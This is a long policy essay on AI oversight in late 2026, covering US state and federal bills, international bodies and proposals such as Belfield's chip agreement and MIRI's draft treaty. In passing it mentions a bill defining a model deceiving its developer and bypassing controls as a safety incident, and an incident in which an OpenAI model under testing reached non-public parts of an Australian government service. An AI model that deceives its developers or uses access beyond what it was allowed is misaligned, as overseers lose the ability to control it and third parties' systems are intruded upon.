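In Congress's first big vote on AI oversight, in May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. The Senate can pass such bills by a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions that have little to do with money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get round this rule by making compliance with the moratorium a condition of broadband grants. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

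Supporters of a single national rule had a reasonable case. A developer offers the same model everywhere, so one large state can in effect set policy for people who cannot vote there. Fifty different laws would also be harder on a small company than on Google. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, adds that the federal government has far more money and expertise than any state, and that only it can realistically handle national security.

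These arguments support a federal rule, but the moratorium did not include one. Bullock observes that it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing." It also threatened popular laws on child safety and deepfakes, and seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to drop it. Supporters failed again that autumn when they tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, and New York's governor signed a new AI law the same month.

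### What three states have built

After California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, the main state bills on frontier AI shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Three of these bills have become law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which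 no other state does, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

The fines are small. A $1 million fine under New York's law is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers, while the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual revenue.

A shortage of expertise is probably a bigger weakness. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory, general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. New York gave its Department of Financial Services some power to write detailed rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal department could. Illinois's law gives nobody explicit power to write such rules. It requires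 audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditing is too new to have many. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors.

Bullock's view of the states is a lawyer's judgement, and he wants a federal regulator. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. But the xAI case is fairly good evidence that a state can compel a company to publish a document without learning much from it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements its law to affect AI governance around the world, so if California regularly accepts uninformative documents, other governments could do the same.

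States can also act against a single company. Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. Under their compromise, Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, accepted a federal regulator, while Trahan, who wanted more oversight, accepted preemption of state laws.

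The draft would have written CAISI into law, moved it out of the standards agency and made it a regulator. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, along with fees from developers and auditors, and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. If CAISI spent nothing on computing, $100 million would pay for about 285 technical employees at the Institute for Progress's estimate of staff costs, compared with 43 on its 2026 funding.

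In exchange, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The scope of this wording was unclear. Bullock expects that courts would consider a law's effect as well as its wording. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which states could not do. Courts might likewise block a state law on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

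Few people liked the draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which opposed it, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." Bullock called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He worried most that it would block future state laws. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so if models became more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, the draft would have kept the legislatures most likely to respond from doing so.

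### The FRONTIER Act loses its preemption clause

Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part of the draft about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause was much narrower. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and enforced general laws. This was close to the one-for-one exchange Bullock had recommended, with a federal version of each kind of state law it displaced.

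The July bill also fixed some of the June draft's definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had pointed out that the draft, unlike the state laws, did not count a model deceiving its developer as a safety incident. The July bill counted such deception if it bypassed controls and revealed a materially greater danger.

Duties increased with a company's size:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or have started to. They would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
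- **Large developers** also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They would publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
- **Very large developers** have revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion. They would also hire an independent verification organization to assess their precautions continuously.

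A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If better algorithms make dangerous models cheaper to train, officials would need to lower the thresholds. Winter and Bullock wanted officials to be able to adjust such definitions for this reason.

By early December Trahan had revised the bill again and removed the provision overriding stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Eighteen months earlier, the House had voted to give up state regulation without getting anything in return. But the change may reduce support for the bill, since Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

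### Three bills compared

Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The table relies on Hashim and colleagues for all three proposals and, where noted, takes details of FRONTIER from the July version.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
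| Regulator | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department, with wide powers for CAISI |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Licensing | No | Yes; release requires approval | No, but models must meet federal safety standards |
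| Power to block | Yes; July version limits orders to 45 or 90 days | Yes | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary |
| Liability | July version has fines but no new liability for harm | None reported | Developers answer for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Limits on the pace of development | None in the July version | None reported | CAISI can limit growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development |
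| Start | July version sets 180 days for the main rules | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Maloy, who represents Utah, values the bill partly because it lets her state set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Obernolte wanted preemption in return for supporting regulation, while Maloy wanted states to remain free to set their own safeguards, so preemption is not the only way to win Republican votes.

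SAFE is also the only one that would let officials slow AI development. CAISI could require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who asked the government to support international work on ways to pace such development. Tracking is much easier to defend than slowing development, because nobody has shown how to measure a model's capabilities well enough to set a legal limit on how fast they improve.

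### Private verifiers or government testers

Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations, and each very large developer would have to retain one. The organization could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer's precautions reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. If it found an imminent danger, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

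Supporters such as Andrew Freedman of Fathom, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, expect competing verifiers to keep up with AI better than fixed rules can. But the company pays the verifier, and Bullock expects the same arrangement in Illinois to make auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The July bill requires licences and an annual report by Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers are independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding, which would address the conflict of interest more directly.

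Another weakness, according to Bullock, was that the June draft let CAISI punish a company for having no auditor but did not clearly require the company to fix the problems an auditor found. The July bill solved this only for imminent dangers, which can lead to an emergency order. If a verifier found poor precautions but no imminent danger, it would still have no obvious way to make the company improve them.

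Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that an independent market for this work does not exist yet. It wants the government to do the testing first and hand some of it to private verifiers as they mature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a similar proposal, observes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent. This favours SAFE's approach, at least at first. But SAFE would need many skilled evaluators on federal salaries, while the other two bills would let private organizations pay market rates.

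MONITOR depends on capacity in another way. If companies cannot release a model without approval, a regulator with too few experts must either delay good models or approve models it doesn't understand. Critics accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of such delays, and the FAA approved the 737 MAX with a similar lack of understanding.

### Who has to go to court

Industry has a stronger complaint about the power to block a model. Anthropic lost its Fable and Mythos sales in June without a detailed written explanation or any independent body to appeal to. The July FRONTIER bill would make it harder to block a model this way. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made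 a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which would presumably rule out another export-control letter. A company that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day for each violation.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes very similar thresholds for harm. But under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model, and evaluators would not need a licence, as The Next Web explained in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic later admitted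 that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, since the government stopped two models in June by sending a letter. But the objection is not sufficient, because officials can easily misuse a power they can use without giving reasons. The more important difference between the two proposals is whether the model is available during a dispute. The July bill would keep it off the market until the dispute was resolved, whereas Anthropic's draft could leave it in public use. A thief or a careless user needs only a few days to do damage. The July bill seems better on this point, because a 45-day limit keeps the harm from a mistaken order fairly low.

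### The proposal to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which went further than any of these bills. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* objected in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026) that existing models already have some of the precursor traits. To stop a technology before it exists, a legislature has to ban something that comes earlier, and current models are already close enough to make the line hard to draw. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

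None of these proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Democrats won both houses in November, which improves the chances of a strong law. But unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They will also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

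### Eighteen months in AI development

Even if SAFE passed, most of it would not apply for 18 months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete half the time. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. If that continued, a delay of 18 months would contain

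18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings, or 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times the task length.

The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Multiplying that by 32 gives 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work.

The delay before a bill passes matters too. If Trump signed SAFE on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 January 2029, 25 months after December 2026. That is long enough for almost seven doublings, or growth by a factor of more than 100. The administration that had prepared the rules would then have less than three weeks to enforce them.

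The calculation is a good reason to doubt that standards written for today's models would still fit when they took effect, even though the extrapolated trend could slow or speed up and a model that completes tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous.

Some delay is unavoidable, because the regulator has to hire people and write rules. But Britain's institute was testing models within a year of its founding, so government access to models could probably start much sooner than 18 months. Incident reports could start even sooner, since developers already send them to California. As drafted, SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model almost immediately, before the government had the evaluators to tell which model to halt. In an emergency during those 18 months, the government would have a better law than it had in June 2026 but would otherwise be in about the same position.

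### Independence from the president

All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. Congress has traditionally given regulators more independence by creating commissions whose members serve fixed terms. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

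In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without alleging inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the three reasons the law gives for removing a commissioner. The questions before the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* were whether this protection violates the Constitution's separation of powers and whether a court may stop a dismissal at all. In September 2025 the Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office while the case was pending.

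The case has little direct effect on the three bills, because an official in the Commerce Department never had this protection. It matters more to anyone who prefers an AI commission modelled on the SEC or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the president can dismiss the members at will, a commission offers little more independence than an office in a department, and takes longer to set up.

Congress can still protect oversight without relying on officials' job security. The July FRONTIER bill required written findings, sent every emergency order to Congress and let companies appeal to a court. It also let state attorneys general who opted in receive incident reports and sue companies for violations. A president could tell the Commerce Department to ignore a favoured company's failures, but could not dismiss the attorney general of California. The states may lack the expertise to judge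 a frontier model by themselves, but with federal test results and audit reports they could enforce the law even if a president did not want it enforced.

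## International bodies for AI, existing and proposed

An American law on frontier AI would not bind a developer in Shenzhen. National rules can still have effects abroad, because a company that sells models in Europe may find it simplest to follow European rules everywhere. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, but it works only on companies that want European customers. Governments have therefore created several international bodies for AI, though as of December 2026 none could inspect a laboratory or stop a model's release.

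### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss how to respond at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, from July 2026. The panel estimates that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size roughly every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lag behind. At that rate, the tasks would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The panel will publish shorter briefs in between, but on subjects such as child safety and the environment.

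The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. That is probably wise, since the panel needs the trust of governments that disagree about policy. But it leaves the recommendations to the Global Dialogue, which is weaker. The Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members but lasted only two days. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Those who sent written submissions also disagreed about its purpose. Governments most wanted help building their own AI industries and skills, while most other groups put safety first.

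On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. The next day he told the Security Council that this should involve common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The deadline is very ambitious, given that governments spent six years negotiating inspections for biological weapons and failed. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to do most of the work.

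### The American rejection of global governance

The United States does not want such a framework. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI." In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Trump again opposed global regulation at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

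The US government has also been leaving international bodies that have nothing to do with AI. In January 2026 Trump ordered it to withdraw from 66 of them, including 31 in the UN system. The list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and a similar panel on biodiversity, two of the bodies researchers most often suggest copying for AI. The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect the same month.

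The American position on AI is easy to explain. According to the UN panel's report, about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States, and 15 percent is in China. A global regulator would therefore restrict American companies more than any others, but the United States would have only one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly.

The US government still cooperates with other countries when it can choose the partners and the subject. Its main project is Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare minerals. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Its founding declaration is nonbinding, and the group does not regulate AI. In a Pax Silica pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities, the State Department plans to record where shipments of chips and other AI equipment come from. The pilot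 is meant to speed up trade, but it could also help a future regulator, because inspectors looking for missing chips would need much the same records.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan. By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

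The organisation is outside the UN and will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims include making AI safe, but its early emphasis is on helping poorer countries use AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that, at the conference where countries signed the agreement, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

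Tanner and colleagues describe a private meeting where experts dismissed the organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments and noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed. The criticism is fair if the organisation is supposed to control dangerous models, because nothing reported so far obliges a member to test one. But China is offering the kind of help that governments ranked first in Geneva, and American offers of that kind are also thin. Countries can also work with both sides, as Kazakhstan has by joining both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation.

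### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

China and the United States have made more progress with each other than either has at the UN. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, after two years without formal talks on its risks (*China-US launch AI dialogue*, 2026). The dialogue's scope was vague. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*), but the Chinese announcement gave no details.

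When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They could not agree on a name for the talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A quick message through the channel might prevent retaliation. But in mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

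An incident from June 2026 shows why the reporting threshold matters. During an internal training and testing exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patient records. If the service had been Chinese, the US government might have considered the incident too minor to report, even though the Chinese government might have considered it an intrusion by a foreign power.

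After Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement is broader than the two countries' 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also much harder to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer thought carefully about a target or simply approved the AI's recommendation.

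### The network of institutes and the Paris Call

National AI testing institutes formed a network in November 2024. Its founding members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. Members compare methods and run joint tests of models. They cannot require a company to take part, and each institute keeps whatever legal powers its government has given it. The network's advantage is that its members test models, which no UN body does.

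Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web pointed out in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026) that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

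### Designs by function

Researchers have proposed much stronger bodies than these. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals and sorts them into seven models by function. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* similarly describes four possible bodies: a scientific commission, a standards organisation that might also monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety laboratory. The table matches each of the seven functions with its closest arrangement in 2026.

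| Function | Existing model | Closest arrangement for AI in 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC | UN scientific panel | Much of the science is unsettled, and companies hold the data |
| Political agreement | G7 and G20 | Global Dialogue; Paris Call | Governments can agree without promising much |
| Common standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Network of national institutes | Standards quickly go out of date |
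| Enforcement | IAEA | None | Major powers would have to accept inspection |
| Emergency response | Cold War hotlines | US–China incident channel | No public threshold for an alert |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | None, apart from joint tests | Companies may not share their models |
| Access to benefits | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | World AI Cooperation Organization | Useful models can also be dangerous |

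The scientific model is the least controversial, but a panel for AI has a harder job than the IPCC did. Maas and Villalobos cite an objection that the IPCC followed almost two decades of joint climate assessments by governments. Climate scientists could also take their own measurements, whereas a panel on AI has to ask companies for much of its evidence.

A joint laboratory could spread the cost of safety research, which individual companies have too little reason to pay for. But safety researchers might do more good inside the companies, where they can study the newest models and influence their design. A laboratory without those models would risk studying problems that developers had already solved or made worse.

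Standards can have some force without an inspectorate. The Financial Action Task Force, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites as a precedent, sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that apply them badly. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries more cautiously, whether or not the countries belong to the task force. In much the same way, members of an AI body could withhold advanced chips from countries that apply its standards badly.

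### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, builds a whole system around those chips. Very few companies can make them. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield's plan has four parts:

1. **National regulation.** Developers tell their government before they train a model above a computing threshold, which starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As models become more capable, the government requires a risk assessment and eventually its approval, both before training and before release.
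2. **An International AI Agency.** The agency helps countries benefit from AI and checks that their national rules are good enough. It grows out of the network of institutes and later tries inspecting data centres itself.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Every advanced chip gets an identity number in a registry, and auditors make random checks. Only countries whose regulation the agency has certified may import these chips.
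4. **An allied partnership.** The United States and its allies train frontier models together at a few secure sites. The project gradually absorbs the companies' own efforts, and only at the end do its members seek agreements with adversaries.

National auditors could sometimes check chips without looking at secret work. In one method Belfield describes, they send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to answer in time, someone may be using it for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing. A busy chip might just be serving customers, so inspectors would use the test only to decide where to look next.

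The first three parts support one another. Countries that want chips have a reason to regulate well, and the agency can concentrate on perhaps 50 national regulators (a guess, since many countries have no large data centres) rather than every company. The fourth part works against them because the United States would help decide who gets chips while running the project that benefits most from rivals' lack of them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai says China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US", and a partnership that deals with adversaries last would look like an example of this. The project would also put the best models in very few hands, which worries those who fear a world government.

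Like other plans based on chips, this one would become less effective as algorithms improved. Belfield accepts that spreading training across many sites would also weaken it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years. Controls on chips could therefore keep a given ability rare for several years but not permanently, while Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

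### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop the development of superintelligent AI instead of supervising it. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building it until that could be done safely. People could keep using existing models.

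The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold. By Belfield's figures, that is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Developers would have to declare runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations and let inspectors monitor them. A separate, lower limit would apply to further training of existing models, since developers could otherwise make those more dangerous without training a new model.

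| | Belfield's plan | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and its allies first, then any country that wants advanced chips | A coalition led by the United States and China, open to others |
| What officials count | Large training runs and individual chips | Much smaller training runs, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s |
| Who inspects | National regulators and auditors, with the international agency checking their work | An international technical body, with help from members' intelligence services |
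| What follows a breach | A company may face penalties and lose access to chips; a country may not import them | Loss of chips and other sanctions; as a last resort, sabotage or military force |

The low limits are meant to leave a margin in case algorithms improve, but they would make the inspectors' job much bigger. Belfield expects his proposal to cover five to ten large companies. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, so MIRI's inspectors would also have to track equipment at universities and small firms.

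MIRI would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, to keep better algorithms from undermining the limits. This ban would be the hardest part of the plan to enforce, because inspectors can count chips, but a new algorithm may exist only in someone's head or a short file. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. A mathematician also might not know in advance whether an idea was illegal.

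The draft would need trust between the United States and China that does not yet exist, and MIRI concedes that the political will is missing. But choosing these two countries is practical because they have about 90 percent of the computing power in the UN panel's figures. An agreement between them could do more than one that every other country signed.

### Whether existing international law is enough

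Many international lawyers think no new body is necessary, according to Maas and Villalobos. Human rights law, the laws of war and the rules on states' responsibility for harm apply whatever technology a government uses. An army that lets software choose its targets must still distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Existing law may even cover some accidents. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to two British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights. By the same reasoning, a government that knew an American or Chinese model had broken into a foreign hospital's computers might have a duty to warn that country's government.

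A great advantage of this view is that general international law binds even countries that refuse to sign anything new. But it helps mainly after the damage is done, and the court can hear a case only if both countries have accepted its jurisdiction. The word "knowingly" also gives governments an incentive to stay ignorant, because a government with no AI testers could truthfully say that it had not known about the danger. Courts could remove that incentive by holding that the government should have found out.

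Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, proposes a middle position in which UN agencies would deal with AI in the fields they already know, such as arms control, human rights and development, mostly through voluntary agreements. Nabil doubts that the UN could agree on anything broader. The General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, passed in 2023, was nonbinding and only stressed the need to address the problem, yet five countries voted against it and eight, including China, abstained.

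Nabil is right that a single agency could not sensibly handle facial recognition, killer robots and economic development. But the same frontier model might help a biologist, a hacker and a general, so it does not fall within any one field. No existing agency has the job of testing such a model before release. Nabil also argues that AI is easier to get into than nuclear technology because the necessary data and knowledge are widely available. That is true of using AI or building a modest model, but few organisations can afford to train a frontier model.

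### A state that refuses to join

How much a refusal matters depends on who refuses and what the body does. If every country except the United States and China joined a treaty, it would cover only about 10 percent of the computing power in the UN panel's figures. A refusal by one of the other countries would matter much less at first. But chips are portable, and a small country outside the treaty could attract developers by letting them work without inspection, much as some countries register foreign ships whose owners want to avoid stricter rules.

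A scientific panel can continue its work without the support of almost any country. The UN panel published its report five months after the United States voted against appointing its members. But the panel loses access to evidence, because American companies hold much of the best evidence and have less reason to share it with a body their government opposes. Joint research is even more vulnerable to this problem, since a safety laboratory without American or Chinese models would have few frontier models to study.

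Standards can apply to companies whose governments refuse to take part. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but they must follow the EU's AI Act to sell models in Europe. A company can still keep its most capable model in its home country, as several do before release, and foreign standards then have little effect.

Belfield's chip agreement would put real pressure on most countries, but less on China, which already faces American export controls and has its own chip industry. China would have more reason to join if certification brought it chips it cannot buy now, but the United States kept export controls out of its September talks on AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Many Chinese experts also reject the whole approach. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet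 Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) object that such controls have not stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them.

If the United States refused, the pressure would be weaker still. American firms design most advanced chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory cut off the machines and factories those firms depend on, but Taiwan relies on American military support and the Netherlands belongs to an alliance led by the United States.

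MIRI's draft treaty would respond to refusal with force. This might work against a small country, though the bombing of Iran is a discouraging precedent, because inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium afterwards. Destroying a data centre would be even less conclusive if the owner had copied the model elsewhere. An attack on Russia or China could start a nuclear war, so the threat would be either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. The treaty therefore depends on the major powers wanting it for their own safety.

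Progress therefore depends mostly on the talks between Washington and Beijing. The experts at Tanner and colleagues' meeting also doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems. Their incident channel requires little of either country, since neither has to admit inspectors or give up any chips. But for it to work, the two countries will have to agree on which events are serious enough to report, and if they can't, they are unlikely to agree on which models are too dangerous to build.

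## What the cases share and where they differ

The US–China incident channel would give each government information about the other's accidents but no power to prevent them. Oversight bodies have struggled with that combination and with several others. The cases suggest that a body needs eight things:

1. access to information about the companies or countries it oversees
2. staff who can judge that information
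3. authority to act on it
4. consequences for anyone who refuses access or disobeys
5. steady money
6. independence from the industry and from the rulers of the day
7. enough speed to act before the harm is done or the technology has changed
8. restraints on its own power

The table rates fourteen bodies, one of which was never created, against these needs. The ratings are rough judgements. A dash means the need hardly arose or there is too little evidence to judge.

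| Body | Information | Skilled staff | Authority | Consequences | Steady money | Independence | Speed | Restraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (as planned in 1946) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | – | Disputed | – | Disputed |
| IAEA | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| OPCW | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
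| Biological Weapons Convention's support unit | No | No | No | No | – | – | No | – |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
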